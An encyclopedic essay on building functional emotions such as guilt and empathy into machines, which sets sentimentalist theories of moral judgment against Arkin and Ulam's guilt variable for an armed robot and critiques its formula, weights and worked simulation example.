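# Building guilt, empathy and other functional emotions into moral machines

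## Guilt, empathy and what sentimentalist ethics asks of them

Machine ethics is the study of how to build machines whose behaviour is guided by moral considerations. A care robot, for example, has to decide how often to remind a patient to take her pills and when to alert her family, while an armed robot has to decide whether to fire. Most designers have used rules or calculations of harm and benefit, but a smaller group has given machines an internal state that plays part of the role guilt, empathy or compassion plays in people. An early example is the guilt variable that the roboticists Ronald Arkin and Patrick Ulam wrote for an armed robot in 2009.

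States of this kind are functional emotions, meaning that they serve some of the functions of an emotion, whether or not the machine feels anything. Even a number counts as one if it rises when a robot does harm and limits what the robot may do next.

Sentimentalism gives philosophers a reason to care about such machines. Sentimentalsts hold that emotions are the basis of moral judgment, or necessary for it. If some version of this view is right, a machine that only follows rules lacks something that moral judgment or moral agency needs. Whether an engineer can supply it depends on what the emotion has to do, and sentimentalists disagree about this, so a machine could meet the requirements of one sentimentalist view but not another.

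### What makes an emotion moral

In *Moral Emotions for Robots*, Arkin started from the best-known list of moral emotions, drawn up by the psychologist Jonathan Haidt. In *The Moral Emotions*, Haidt (2003) defined them as emotions linked to the interests or welfare of society as a whole, or at least of people other than the one who has the emotion. Anger on reading about an injustice in another country fits this definition better than fear or joy, which mostly concern what happens to oneself.

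On this account, an emotion is more moral the more easily events in which a person has no stake can trigger it, and the more it inclines the person towards acts that help others or uphold the social order. Because both features come in degrees, Haidt drew no sharp line between moral and non-moral emotions, and he called his own placement of particular emotions highly speculative. Anger, for example, can score high on both features, as in indignation on behalf of a stranger, or low on both, as in rage born of sexual frustration.

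He sorted the emotions into four families:

- Contempt, anger and disgust condemn other people.
- Shame, embarrassment and guilt concern oneself.
- Compassion responds to another's suffering.
- Gratitude and elevation, the uplift people feel on seeing someone act well, respond to another's goodness.

Haidt counted the first family among the moral emotions because he thought morality includes punishment and exclusion as well as kindness. He conceded that disgust has supported moral orders that most of his readers would find immoral. A designer who copied all the human moral emotions would also copy disgust's tendency to support such orders.

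Haidt's second definition of the moral emotions is that they are the emotions humans have and an imaginary, perfectly selfish creature lacks. She cooperates only when she expects a net gain, retaliates only when she benefits, and has no reaction to good or bad things that happen to others. This definition suits machines rather well, because a program that maximises its own expected payoff starts out close to her position.

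Here, a moral emotion is an emotion tied to the interests of others or to moral rules. This definition is slightly broader than Haidt's first one and includes guilt over breaking a rule when nobody was hurt.

### Guilt and its neighbours

Guilt is an unpleasant response to an act of one's own that one sees as wrong, and it tends to produce restraint, apology and repair. Legal guilt is different, because a person who commits a crime is guilty of it whatever she feels, and a person can feel guilty about a crime she only imagines she committed. The Cogs Project's *Is Guilt a Moral Emotion?* starts from this difference and then breaks the feeling into parts. On what the essay calls the standard account, guilt contains an appraisal that one's act fell below a moral standard, an unpleasant feeling, and a push to make amends, such as by apologising or compensating someone.

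A guilty person judges an act to be bad, whereas an ashamed person judges the self to be defective. Shame makes people want to hide or withdraw, while guilt makes them apologise and confess. Guilty people mostly want to restore the relationship, and Haidt found little empirical support for the old psychoanalytic idea that they want to suffer. He relied on a review by Roy Baumeister and colleagues, which found that guilt arises overwhelmingly between people who share a bond, and most strongly when the harm threatens that bond. People also feel guilty about harming strangers, but less often and less intensely. Anthropologists have reported cultures that barely distinguish guilt as a separate emotion and give shame the larger role, so an engineer who models "human guilt" is probably modelling a somewhat Western version of it.

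Regret is broader than guilt or shame. It is the wish that something had gone otherwise, and one can regret bad weather. Regret is not always easy to tell from guilt. Someone who was saving for a holiday and spends the money on sweets may say that she feels guilty, though she thinks the choice was morally neutral. The Cogs Project counts this as real guilt and concludes that guilt need not involve a moral appraisal at all. Haidt looked at similar cases, such as guilt about breaking a diet, and judged that those that amount to more than regret are shame mislabelled as guilt. The disagreement is partly about words. The moral cases are the ones that matter to a machine builder, and the definition above covers only those.

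### Two kinds of empathy

Affective empathy is coming to share another's emotional state because they are in it. Cognitive empathy is working out what another feels without necessarily sharing it. A con artist needs a lot of cognitive empathy but does better without affective empathy.

Older books call the first kind sympathy, a word that now usually means concern for someone. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Sentimentalism* (2014) traces two accounts of how it works. David Hume thought that an observer sees the effects of a passion, such as tears, and comes to have the passion by association. Adam Smith thought that the observer imagines being in the other's position and responds to that. The two accounts can differ on what the observer feels when the other person misjudges her own situation, since Smith's observer may feel what the circumstances call for rather than what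 that person feels.

Neither mechanism is impartial. As Hume knew, people most easily take on the feelings of those who are near to them or like them. *Empathy and Moral Judgment* (Kauppinen, 2016) gives a modern example. In September 2015, photographs of a drowned Syrian boy on a Turkish beach led many Europeans to believe, apparently for the first time, that rich countries had a duty to people in desperate need. The crisis had begun long before, but empathy moved them only once they saw the photographs. Kauppinen felt sadness and anger, and could not help thinking of his own son, who was about the same age.

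### Four claims about emotion and morality

"Morality depends on emotion" can mean several things, and a philosopher can accept one of them while rejecting the rest. Four matter for machines.

The causal claim is that emotions cause moral judgments. Haidt's later work defends a strong version, in which most moral judgments are quick intuitions set off by flashes of feeling, and people offer reasons afterwards to defend the judgment they have already made. His most famous evidence comes from a story about harmless incest between siblings, which subjects condemned without, he claimed, being able to say why. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports the fair reply that sibling incest carries an obvious risk of emotional damage, and that people may respond to a reason before they can put it into words.

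In Shaun Nichols's version of the causal claim, people have a general ability to follow rules and, separately, emotional dispositions such as an aversion to suffering in others. They treat a rule as moral rather than merely conventional when it forbids a type of act they already react against. Once such rules are in place, a person can apply one without feeling anything at that moment, as Smith had noticed about most everyday moral judgments. If sentimentalism amounts to no more than this, a machine might need no emotions of its own, because it could apply rules that people have already sorted into moral and conventional by their emotional reactions.

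The constitution claim is stronger. It holds that moral judgments consist of sentiments. Philosophers usually trace it to Hume, though he can be read as making only the causal claim. He connected moral approval with a special kind of pleasure that comes from considering a character "without reference to our particular interest". In Jesse Prinz's modern version, a sentiment is a standing disposition to feel certain emotions, such as anger at other people's thefts and guilt at one's own, and a moral judgment is the emotion that occurs when something triggers the disposition. He takes emotions to be perceptions of changes in one's own body, which represent whatever they have the function of detecting. Taken literally, this requires a moral judge to have a body and to sense it.

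As Eggers (2022) explains in *Are emotions necessary and sufficient for moral judgement*, Prinz takes experiments to show that emotional responses are both necessary and sufficient for moral judgment, and infers that moral judgments are made of emotional responses. This doesn't follow, because two things can always occur together without one being made of the other. Jones (2006) challenged the evidence itself, some of which comes from studies in which subjects hypnotized to feel disgust gave harsher moral verdicts. Genuine moral judgments have to respond to reasons, and a jolt of disgust doesn't. Jones argued that if a subject learned that her verdict came entirely from the hypnotist and still wouldn't withdraw it, we shouldn't credit her with a grasp of moral concepts.

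Neosentimentalism is meant to meet that demand. Its central claim, called the fittingness claim, is that to judge an act wrong is to judge that guilt or resentment about it would be fitting. An emotion is fitting when its object has the features that the emotion attributes to it, as fear fits a real danger. In Allan Gibbard's classic statement, to think stealing wrong is to think it rational for the thief to feel guilty and for others to resent him, unless an excuse such as ignorance or force applies. The judgment is about an emotion, so a person can make it while calm. A machine could perhaps learn when guilt is fitting without ever feeling any. Some philosophers close to this tradition would disagree. John McDowell held that nobody really possesses the relevant moral conceptions unless they already influence that person's will.

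Justin D'Arms and Daniel Jacobson, who gave neosentimentalism its name, apply fittingness to the shameful, the funny and the disgusting but deny that "wrong" means "worthy of guilt". Olson's (2023) review of their book *Rational Sentimentalism* describes their central example, in which Agamemnon sacrifices his daughter Iphigenia so that his fleet can succeed at Troy. Even if he did what he morally ought to have done, he betrayed his child, and guilt still fits. D'Arms and Jacobson conclude that to feel guilt is to appraise an act as either a wrong or a personal betrayal. Olson is unconvinced. He replies that a betrayal may always be wrong in one respect even when it is permissible overall, in which case guilt fits Agamemnon's act in exactly that respect. This seems a good reply. He also complains that the book leaves obscure what fittingness is and how anyone could know about it, a problem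 that remains for an engineer who has to specify when guilt is fitting.

The agency claim is about who counts as a responsible agent, rather than about judgment. It goes back to P. F. Strawson's 1962 essay on free will, *Freedom and Resentment*. The pessimists in that debate argued that just punishment requires moral guilt, guilt requires responsibility, responsibility requires freedom, and freedom requires determinism to be false. Strawson turned instead to what people do when they hold each other responsible. They demand a degree of goodwill, and they respond with "reactive attitudes" when they do or don't get it. Teaching material from the Open University lists the three kinds he described. People feel resentment and related attitudes about how others treat them, indignation about how others treat third parties, and compunction, guilt and remorse about how they themselves treat others.

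Strawson wrote little about guilt, but his view gives it a large role. *One Reactive Attitude to Rule Them All* notes that, for Strawson, lacking any capacity for self-directed attitudes such as guilt is grounds for exempting someone from the moral community. Other people may still manage, treat or restrain the exempt person, but they do not resent him. A machine that made flawless moral judgments but could not feel guilt would seem to be in the same position.

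### The rationalist denial

The sentimentalist account may be wrong. Rationalists hold that reasoning alone can produce moral judgments. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Anti-Rationalist Arguments* traces modern sentimentalism to a dispute with philosophers such as Ralph Cudworth and Samuel Clarke, and the dispute continues. Joshua May, a recent defender of rationalism, points out that moral judgments hardly change when experimenters induce an irrelevant emotion, such as disgust at a foul smell. They do change with information about whether the agent acted intentionally or used personal force. May takes this as evidence that people reach moral judgments by inference, often quickly and unconsciously.

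Nichols cites studies in which psychopaths fail to tell moral rules from conventional ones although their reasoning is intact, but May, following Heidi Maibom, thinks that defects of reasoning explain their failures better. On motivation, Michael Smith argues that a person is incoherent if she believes a fully rational and informed version of herself would want her to do something but has no desire to do it. On this view, reason can motivate people by itself.

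The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy grants that May's evidence corrects exaggerations like Haidt's but doubts that it does sentimentalism much further damage. People condemn the kinds of act that already make them angry, and that make apes angry too, which a rationalist has to treat as a coincidence. Hume himself said that much reasoning often has to come before the sentiment that settles a moral judgment. This reply seems right about the causal claim. The experiments leave the agency claim largely untouched, since they have no bearing on who is a fit target for resentment. But if the rationalists turn out to be right about judgment, a machine without emotions lacks nothing that moral judgment requires, and artificial guilt becomes one engineering option among others.

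### Five requirements

If some sentimentalist claim is true, a human case can help show what an artificial emotion would have to be like. A driver looks down at her phone, turns across a cycle lane and knocks a man off his bicycle, breaking his wrist. She feels sick about what she has done. She calls an ambulance, apologises, pays for the bicycle, and from then on keeps the phone in the glove compartment.

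Her guilt has five features that matter to sentimentalists: object, fit, concern, motivation and feeling. The list is meant for comparing machines. No single theory requires all five, and some of the philosophers above would leave out one or two.

*Object* means that the state is about the agent's own act, in the case of guilt, or another's plight, in the case of compassion, and presents it as wrong or bad. The fittingness claim supports this requirement most directly, because an emotion that is about nothing can be neither fitting nor unfitting. Prinz's version of the constitution claim also supports it, since he takes emotions to represent what they detect. Without such an object, the driver is merely low after the collision, or upset about the scratch on her bonnet.

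The requirement excludes any machine whose "guilt" is a general-purpose penalty signal. Haidt once compared the source of moral intuitions to a constantly moving gauge of liking and disliking, and critics objected that people do not think everything they dislike is wrong. The same objection applies to the penalty signal, so something has to tie it to an act and represent that act as wrong.

*Fit* means that the state strengthens and weakens with the reasons for it. The fittingness claim and Jones's argument about hypnosis support this requirement. If the driver learns from camera footage a week later that a van had already hit the cyclist and thrown him into her path, her guilt should ease, even if some horror remains. If her guilt does not change, or if she would have felt just as guilty about a bent mudguard, it is not responding to reasons.

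People regularly fail this test. Those who fear flying often know that the drive to the airport is the more dangerous part of the trip. So the test can require only that an emotion generally changes with the evidence, and that a mismatch counts as a mistake.

Whether an emotion is fitting is also a separate question from whether it would be good to have. D'Arms and Jacobson discuss a lorry driver who kills a child through no fault of his own. They say that his guilt is not fitting, but that he is admirable for feeling it. The Cogs Project imagines the reverse, in which powerful aliens will destroy the Earth unless a wrongdoer stops feeling guilty. She then has an overriding reason to stop, but her guilt is still as fitting as before. Producing the best conduct can likewise be an excellent reason for a designer to set a guilt variable at a particular level, but it is not the kind of reason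 that makes guilt fitting.

*Concern* means that the state comes from regard for the person affected. Suppose the driver apologises only because she is afraid of losing her licence. The cyclist gets the same words and money, but if he learned her motive, he would probably feel that he had not had an apology. On Strawson's theory, this is because people look for goodwill in each other's conduct, beyond its results. The agency claim is therefore the main support here. The branch of sentimentalism that begins from benevolence or empathy also offers support. Michael Slote, for instance, thinks moral approval is a warm feeling that an observer catches from the warmth of an agent who cares about others.

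Prinz (2011) argued that concern does not have to depend on affective empathy, and that empathy is not part of the foundation of moral judgment. On his account, empathy is neither a component nor a necessary cause of moral judgment, which rests instead on emotions such as anger, disgust, guilt and admiration, and its biases can do harm. He thought that concern "fares somewhat better" than empathy, though it too was of limited use. Kauppinen (2013), in *Empathy, Emotion Regulation, and Moral Judgment*, defended empathy against this charge of partiality by drawing on the older sentimentalists' idea that people regulate their first reactions. Hume's observer corrects her reactions by taking up a point of view that others can share, and Smith's asks what an impartial spectator would feel. A requirement of concern is compatible with both sides, since it requires regard for the victim whether or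 not that regard comes through affective empathy.

A harder objection is that someone might apologise purely because it is the right thing to do, with no warmth towards the cyclist, and many people would think her conduct entirely moral. Critics have raised this objection against Slote. It is a good reason not to make concern a condition of all moral action. It is a weaker reason not to make concern a condition of guilt, since guilt with no thought for the victim looks more like discomfort at having broken a rule.

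*Motivation* means that the state moves the agent to restraint or repair. Without it, the driver thinks she did wrong and feels dreadful, but has the phone in her hand again the next morning. The best-known argument for this requirement comes from the constitution claim. Its premises are that moral judgments motivate by themselves, at least a little, and that beliefs alone never do. On the first premise, a person wholly unmoved by the thought that an act is wrong does not really think it wrong. The conclusion is that moral judgments must consist, at least in part, of states other than beliefs. Rationalists like Michael Smith reject this conclusion, but Smith agrees that a rational person acts on her moral beliefs, so the requirement also has support outside sentimentalism. D'Arms and Jacobson reach the requirement from the theory of emotion. They identify guilt, like basic emotions such as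 fear and anger, by a characteristic goal and urge to act.

The Cogs Project proposes that guilt motivates people to get rid of the guilt, and that making amends is only one way to do so. In its example, a man promises to look after a friend's apartment, stops checking it, and later learns that a leak has caused serious damage, including to the neighbour's flat below. He feels bad, and responds by blaming the pipes and then the friend. Other people apologise insincerely to stop the complaints. The proposal may overstate things, since one could equally say that guilt motivates people to make amends and that self-protection sometimes stops them. Either way, if a designer builds guilt as a quantity that the system acts to reduce, the system will make amends only when that is the easiest way to reduce it.

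*Feeling* means that the agent experiences the state. Without it, the driver still calls the ambulance, apologises, pays, and drives more carefully for years, but she feels nothing about having injured someone. Prinz's version of the constitution claim most clearly requires feeling, as does Hume's account on the stronger reading. The agency claim also seems to require it, at least if Strawson's guilt and remorse are the felt emotions they appear to be.

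The fittingness claim does not obviously require feeling, because one can judge guilt fitting without feeling guilty. Even philosophers who identify moral judgments with non-cognitive states have come to rely less on feeling. In 1936 A. J. Ayer wrote of a special ethical feeling. His successors could find no single feeling that all moral thoughts share, and they came to define moral attitudes by their causes and effects in a person's psychology. A machine might meet a definition of that sort. The most disputed question about functional emotions is whether guilt itself, and not just the judgment that guilt is fitting, could be defined the same way.

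## Arkin and Ulam's guilt variable for an armed robot

In *An ethical adaptor*, Arkin and Ulam (2009) defined a robot's guilt purely by its causes and effects. The guilt is a number in the robot's control software that goes up when the robot's weapons do more damage than the robot predicted, or when someone on its own side criticises what it did. As the number goes up, the software switches off the robot's weapons, starting with the most destructive.

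The work came out of a US Army project. According to Communications of the ACM, Arkin proposed the project in 2006 and received $300,000 over three years, far less than any of his earlier Defense Department grants. He hypothesized that robots could eventually fight more humanely than soldiers do. *An Ethical Basis for Autonomous System Deployment* (Arkin, 2009) also reported a survey about robots in war. Of the respondents, 59% thought sympathy would be beneficial in a military robot, 49% thought guilt would be, and 75% opposed anger. The typical respondent was a man in his twenties or thirties with a positive attitude to robots, so the figures are a poor guide to wider opinion.

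### The governor and the adaptor

In Arkin's design, the "ethical adaptor" holds the guilt variable and restricts the robot after harm has occurred. People often attribute the variable to the "ethical governor", a separate module that blocks any proposed lethal action that breaks a coded constraint. Arkin's final report to the Army lists the two modules as separate pieces of work, each with its own demonstration video.

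In *Moral Decision-making in Autonomous Systems*, Arkin, Ulam and Wagner wrote that guilt should follow suspected violations of the same constraints that the governor enforces. The adaptor also uses a damage estimate that the governor produces.

The governor takes its name from James Watt's device for keeping a steam engine within safe limits. It sits between the software that proposes actions and the hardware that carries them out. Before the robot can fire, the governor checks that the target has been identified with enough certainty. It then checks the attack against prohibitions drawn from the laws of war and the mission's rules of engagement, and any match stops the attack. If nothing prohibits the attack, at least one rule of engagement must require it. Finally, the governor searches the available weapons, firing patterns and release positions for a combination likely to destroy the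 target with little damage to anything else. If it finds no proportionate option, the robot does not fire.

In one simulated test, a drone found enemy soldiers at a funeral, inside a zone where it had permission to attack. The control software proposed attacking them, as it did with every identified enemy in these tests. The governor blocked the attack because the cemetery counted as a cultural landmark, and one of the prohibitions protects cultural property.

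The governor's decisions depend on the information it receives. The design assumes that a robot can reliably tell soldiers from civilians, which Arkin and colleagues conceded was beyond the technology of the time in most situations. Even a robot that could do so would sometimes mispredict a bomb's effects. The adaptor is for cases such as when the governor approves a strike predicted to kill no civilians and the strike kills two.

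Arkin and colleagues therefore wanted guilt to result only from unintended effects. People also feel guilty about deliberate wrongs, which are the clearest cases of guilt. In theory, the robot never commits these because the governor blocks them first.

### What makes the number rise

Of the emotions on Haidt's list, the adaptor includes only guilt, and two kinds of event can raise it.

The first is the robot's own assessment of a strike. After firing, the robot estimates the actual damage from its sensors, reports by commanders on the ground and any other intelligence. It considers civilian casualties, casualties on its own side and damage to civilian buildings. For each type of damage, the adaptor compares the observed amount *d* with the amount *d̂* that the governor predicted before firing. Guilt rises if

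*d* − *d̂* > *t*,

where *t* is a tolerance that the designer chooses. With a tolerance of zero for civilian casualties, one unexpected death is enough.

The other kind of event is criticism from operators or other friendly personnel. The people the robot bombs have no way to complain, although in ordinary life the injured party is usually the first to say that someone should feel guilty.

Because the self-assessment compares the outcome of a strike with a prediction, the adaptor's guilt partly measures how wrong the robot's forecast was. If the robot expects a strike to kill ten civilians, the governor permits it as proportionate to the target's importance, and ten civilians die, the self-assessment adds no guilt. If the robot expects no deaths and one civilian dies, guilt rises. Many people would expect a pilot who knowingly killed ten civilians to feel something like guilt even if the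 strike was justified, much as guilt still seems to fit Agamemnon. One can defend the design by saying that the ten deaths were lawful and the governor had already taken them into account.

### A model of teenagers' guilt

Arkin and Ulam adapted a model by the psychologists Dirk Smits and Paul De Boeck to decide how much guilt to add. They had also looked at other models, including one in which guilt makes a person less willing to interact with someone she has offended until she has a chance to repair the offence. They preferred Smits and De Boeck's model largely because it contains a threshold for guilt, which suited a robot that has to stop at some point.

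The model comes from a questionnaire study that Smits (2003) describes in detail in *Item response models for self-report data on emotional responses*. Forty-six students aged 17 to 19 wrote about times they had felt guilty, and the researchers chose ten of the accounts, including ones about copying someone's homework, a borrowed jacket that was stolen, and failing to prevent an accident at a youth group. They then gave all ten to 270 students of the same age, and 268 returned the questionnaire. For each situation, the students answered whether they would feel that they had violated a moral or personal code, worry about what they had done, want to make up for it, and feel guilty.

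The central equation is

logit(*P*) = *a*(*β* − *θ*).

*P* is the probability that a given person feels guilty in a given situation. *β* is the situation's power to induce guilt, and *θ* is the person's threshold, so a person with a low *θ* feels guilty easily. The number *a* determines how sharply the chance of guilt depends on the difference between *β* and *θ* in a particular situation. The logit of a probability is the natural logarithm of the odds, ln[*P*/(1 − *P*)]. When *β* equals *θ*, the right-hand side is zero and the chance of guilt is 50%. If *a* is 1, the chance is about 73% when *β* is one unit above *θ*, and about 88% when it is two units above.

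*β* is a weighted sum of a situation's power to produce each component of guilt, plus a constant *τ*. Smits and De Boeck estimated weights of 0.245 for the sense of having violated a norm, 0.591 for worrying about the act and 0.300 for wanting to make up for it. They warned against drawing strong general conclusions from ten situations and such a narrow age range.

Arkin and Ulam kept the right-hand side and changed the left:

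Guilt = *a*(*β* − *θ*).

The formula now gives an amount of guilt rather than a probability. This amount has no upper limit, so the designer has to set one. A negative value of *β* − *θ* means that a student is less likely than not to feel guilt, but for a robot it would mean a negative amount of guilt, and a minor accident would then cancel some of the guilt from a massacre. Arkin and Ulam did not allow guilt to fall during a mission, so the software would have to treat negative results as zero.

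The other symbols changed their meanings too. In the robot, *θ* is a threshold that someone sets before the mission, *τ* comes from the operator's input, and *a* is a number between 0 and 1 that gets smaller as the mission becomes more important. Four measures of damage replace the three psychological components:

- casualties on the robot's own side
- civilian casualties
- civilian casualties beyond those that the target's military importance allows
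- damage to civilian buildings beyond what the target's importance allows.

Worry and the wish to make amends made up more than three-quarters of the total weight in the students' guilt, and the robot's guilt has no counterpart to either. It represents a violated norm only as damage beyond what the target allows. The psychological study therefore provides the form of the equation but no reason to think that the robot's guilt behaves like a person's. Someone who had never heard of the study could have written a weighted sum of damage with a cut-off.

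### How guilt disarms the robot

Each new amount of guilt is added to a running total, which cannot fall during the mission. The designers sort the robot's weapons into classes by destructive power and give each class a threshold, which is lower for more destructive weapons. When the total passes a threshold, the adaptor disables that class for the rest of the mission. When the total reaches its maximum, the adaptor disables all the weapons, but the robot can stay in the field for reconnaissance or surveillance.

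An operator can override the adaptor if he explicitly takes responsibility and accepts an outside review. Another module, the responsibility advisor, handles these disputes. Communications of the ACM reported that if the robot refuses to fire and the operator insists, two people have to sign off, and military lawyers receive a message so they can review the case. Arkin hoped this would discourage illegal attacks. Because of the override, the robot's guilt restrains it only as long as the people in charge agree.

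The design also includes an after-action review, which would examine what caused the guilt once the robot is back and could add new prohibitions to the governor's list for future missions. Arkin and colleagues had not implemented this review, so the robot can lose its weapons over a mistake without learning what the mistake was.

### A worked example

Arkin and colleagues demonstrated the adaptor in MissionLab, their simulator for robot missions. An unmanned helicopter patrols between two zones where it has orders to attack enemy fighters. It carries guided bombs, Hellfire missiles and a chain gun, each in a separate weapon class. The maximum guilt is 100, and the mission's medium importance sets *a* to 0.75.

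In the first zone the helicopter drops a guided bomb on an enemy unit. It has predicted no civilian casualties and no excessive damage to buildings. Soldiers nearby then find that the bomb has killed two civilians, and the helicopter detects that it has badly damaged a civilian building. The adaptor adds up the damage like this:

| Type of damage | Weight | Value in the example | Contribution before scaling |
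|---|---|---|---|
| Casualties on the robot's own side | ∞ | 0 | counted as 0 |
| Civilian casualties | 1 | 2 | 2 |
| Civilian casualties beyond what the target allows | 50 | 1 | 50 |
| Damage to buildings beyond what the target allows | 25 | 1 | 25 |

The total is 77, and 0.75 × (2×1 + 1×50 + 1×25) = 57.75.

This is above the threshold for the guided bombs, so the adaptor disables them, and the helicopter flies on with its missiles and gun. In the second zone it attacks another target with a Hellfire missile and again causes more civilian casualties than predicted. Guilt reaches the maximum, and the adaptor disables all the weapons. Arkin and colleagues gave no sum for this second strike, but it must have added at least 42.25 to guilt.

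The published sum does not subtract *θ*, which amounts to setting the robot's threshold at zero. The feature that made Smits and De Boeck's model attractive therefore has no effect in the example, and the weapon thresholds take its place.

The sum also begins with 0 × ∞, for the casualties on the robot's own side. The infinity is meant to send guilt to its maximum after one such casualty, but zero times infinity has no defined value. Under the usual standard for computer arithmetic, the result is "not a number", which is never greater than any threshold, so a program that evaluated the sum literally would never disarm the robot. A separate check for friendly casualties would avoid this, and the prototype evidently handled the problem somehow.

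The third row is odder. Arkin and colleagues defined this component as the number of civilian casualties beyond those allowed, but they entered two unexpected deaths as 1 because they treated the error as an underestimate "of a single magnitude". If the target allowed no civilian deaths and each death counted separately, the result would be 0.75 × (2 + 100 + 25) = 95.25, and the helicopter would have lost nearly all its weapons after one bomb, instead of only one class of them.

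Arkin and colleagues wrote that they had chosen the guilt weights arbitrarily, that nobody should use them in a real mission, and that the prototype was "proof of concept only". The weights would be hard to defend as a moral view, since one casualty among the robot's own forces produces maximum guilt, while a civilian death that the target's importance allows adds 1 and excessive damage to a building adds 25. The simulation shows that the adaptor does what its designers intended, but it does not show whether the adaptor would save civilians, which would depend on numbers that nobody has justified.

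### The same deaths on a more important mission

The scaling factor *a* is 1 for a mission of low military necessity, 0.75 for medium and 0.5 for high. The same two deaths and damaged building therefore produce 77 units of guilt on a low-necessity mission, 57.75 on the medium-necessity mission in the example, and 38.5 on a high-necessity one. If the bombs had a threshold of 50, only the robot on the high-necessity mission would keep them.

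One could defend this as proportionality. Just war theory permits some harm to civilians if it is proportionate to the ends that justify the attack. Two deaths might be excessive in an attack on a small patrol but acceptable in one that ends a siege. If the second attack is less wrong, less guilt is appropriate for it.

But the adaptor already accounts for importance. The two heavily weighted components in the example measure only the harm beyond what the target's importance allows, and the scaling factor then discounts this excess again because the mission is important. The first discount is for the target's importance and the second is for the mission's, but it's hard to see why harm that nothing justified should count for half as much because the rest of the operation mattered.

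The discount also makes little sense if guilt is a warning about the robot's reliability. A robot that predicts no deaths and causes two has made the same mistake on either mission, and is presumably just as likely to make it again.

A commander could have a practical reason for reducing the robot's guilt when military necessity is high, since disarming a robot is more disruptive in the middle of an important operation. But this is a reason to tolerate more harm before disarming it, which is the effect *a* has. Within a single mission, halving every amount of guilt has the same effect as doubling every threshold. If each strike did the same harm as the one in the example, the robot would reach its maximum on the second strike at low or medium necessity and on the third at high necessity, after two more deaths. One could argue for this as a policy about risk, but it seems to be a defect in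 an account of guilt, because the usefulness of keeping a robot armed has no bearing on how much guilt its past acts deserve.

### Is it only a damage counter?

One objection is that the adaptor is just a damage counter with a cut-off. Many countries add penalty points to a driver's record for each offence and suspend her licence when the points reach a fixed total. The points respond to what she did and restrict what she may do next, but nobody would call them her guilt. The robot would have behaved the same way if Arkin and Ulam had named their variable "damage score".

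Georgia Tech's *Giving Robots a Humane Touch* (2009) introduced the adaptor as "modeled on human feelings of guilt". Arkin and colleagues explained more carefully, in a footnote, that "guilt" refers to the value of a variable, not to an inner sense of guilt such as a human might have. The robot's lack of feeling is therefore no objection to their position. The question is whether the variable functions enough like guilt to deserve the name.

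Like guilt, the variable responds to the robot's own acts and to criticism, and it leads to restraint. But Arkin and colleagues also considered it characteristic of guilt to be about a particular act, and the variable is not. The adaptor calculates an amount for each strike and adds it to a single total. A total of 80 could come from one terrible strike or several lesser ones, and the robot's weapons would be restricted in the same way.

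The restriction also doesn't depend on what went wrong. Suppose the helicopter failed to detect the two civilians because its map was out of date. Taking away its bombs would make the next explosion smaller but wouldn't correct the map. Similarly, in the demonstration, the helicopter switches to a less destructive weapon after the first strike, but it underestimates the damage again and more civilians are hurt. A person who felt guilty would normally ask herself how she came to make the mistake. The adaptor leaves that question to the review, which Arkin and colleagues had not yet built.

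The robot also remains as inclined to attack as before. It still follows its orders to engage enemy fighters, using whatever weapons it has left. A driver who no longer wants to look at her phone at the wheel differs from one whose phone locks when the car moves, though both may drive equally safely. The philosophers Antoni Gomila and Alberto Amengual, who want emotions to motivate a moral machine, would presumably want a robot more like the first driver. The robot also has no tendency to help the people it has injured or to make amends.

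Arkin and colleagues replied to doubts about their many adjustable numbers by pointing out that the design errs toward safety. When outcomes are uncertain or the robot's information turns out to be wrong, the robot can only become less destructive. They argued that a robot "willing and able to throw down one's arms" after unexpected events is better than one without such a mechanism.

This defence of the cut-off is reasonable, but it doesn't answer the objection, because a damage counter with the same thresholds would disable the robot's weapons at the same moment. The defence also compares the adaptor only with having no mechanism. A simpler rule would disable every weapon after the first unexpected civilian death, until a human had investigated. In the demonstration, this rule would have prevented the second strike and the casualties it caused. It would also have made the robot less useful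 to the army. Someone would have to argue openly about that trade-off, and calling the more permissive arrangement "guilt" doesn't settle it.

Arkin might not have minded this objection much. In an earlier discussion of emotion in robots, he described most roboticists as pragmatic and proposed to ask what capabilities emotions, "however defined", can give a robot that an unemotional robot cannot have. The guilt variable does badly on that test, since an unemotional counter could give the robot the same capability. The objection seems to succeed against the claim that the adaptor models guilt in any rich sense, but it does not affect the more modest claim that a robot should have some way of losing its weapons when it keeps making mistakes.

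### Compassion in the laws of war

The adaptor does not include compassion, and Arkin and colleagues acknowledged that some people would consider this a serious deficit in a battlefield robot. They explained that there were few psychological models of compassion they could turn into software. But they argued that a robot that strictly obeys the laws of war does show compassion towards civilians, the wounded, other noncombatants, civilian property and the environment, because those laws already incorporate a good deal of it.

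This argument has some merit. If an enemy soldier has surrendered or is wounded, the governor rules out an attack and the robot notifies friendly forces to take him prisoner. A compassionate soldier might do the same, and the prisoner is no worse off because software spared him rather than compassion. The argument also fits the view that people's feelings shape moral rules which they can later apply without feeling anything.

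But it shows only that compassionate people helped to write the rules. The governor can enforce those rules without responding to anyone's suffering, just as a speed limiter on a lorry protects pedestrians without feeling compassion for them. The simulated drone spared the soldiers at the funeral because they were standing near a cultural landmark, a prohibition that would not have applied in an open field. A human soldier might hold his fire there out of pity, even if the enemy were a lawful target. The robot has nothing that could serve the same function, and the adaptor would not register the deaths afterwards, because enemy casualties are not among its four components.

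If lawmakers can supply compassion in advance, the best reason they can't supply guilt too is that rules written beforehand cannot cover the case in which the robot followed them and civilians died anyway. The adaptor is useful in that case, though the task requires a response to failure more than an emotion.

### After 2009

There is no public record of any armed force using the adaptor. Arkin told Communications of the ACM that he did not know whether the Defense Department would ever use his architecture. He had submitted the project and received "little or no feedback", though the department was still talking to him.

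He did try to take the method out of the military. Arkin, Scheutz and Tickle-Degnen, in *Preserving Dignity in Patient Caregiver Relationships Using Moral Emotions and Robots*, described a project, with funding from the US National Science Foundation, on people in the early stages of Parkinson's disease. The disease can stiffen a patient's face so that she looks cold or apathetic when she isn't, and caregivers may come to treat her accordingly. The researchers wanted a robot to help convey what the patient was feeling. Until then guilt was the only moral emotion that the adaptor had handled, and they planned to add empathy with the same formula:

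Empathy = *a*(*β* − *θ*).

Here *a* reflects how necessary an empathic response is, and the result would affect the robot's words, its gestures and how close it stands to people. Using one equation for both emotions is convenient for an engineer, but it also means that the equation isn't specific to guilt. Only the events that raise the number and the behaviour it produces can make it guilt in one robot and empathy in another. In the armed robot, damage reports raised the number, and the result was disabled weapons.

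A decade after the original design, Arkin, Borenstein and Wagner gave moral emotions a different role in *Competing Ethical Frameworks Mediated by Moral Emotions in HRI* (2019). Their project, which also had National Science Foundation funding, aimed to study how a robot could use moral emotions to reconcile conflicting recommendations from different ethical frameworks.

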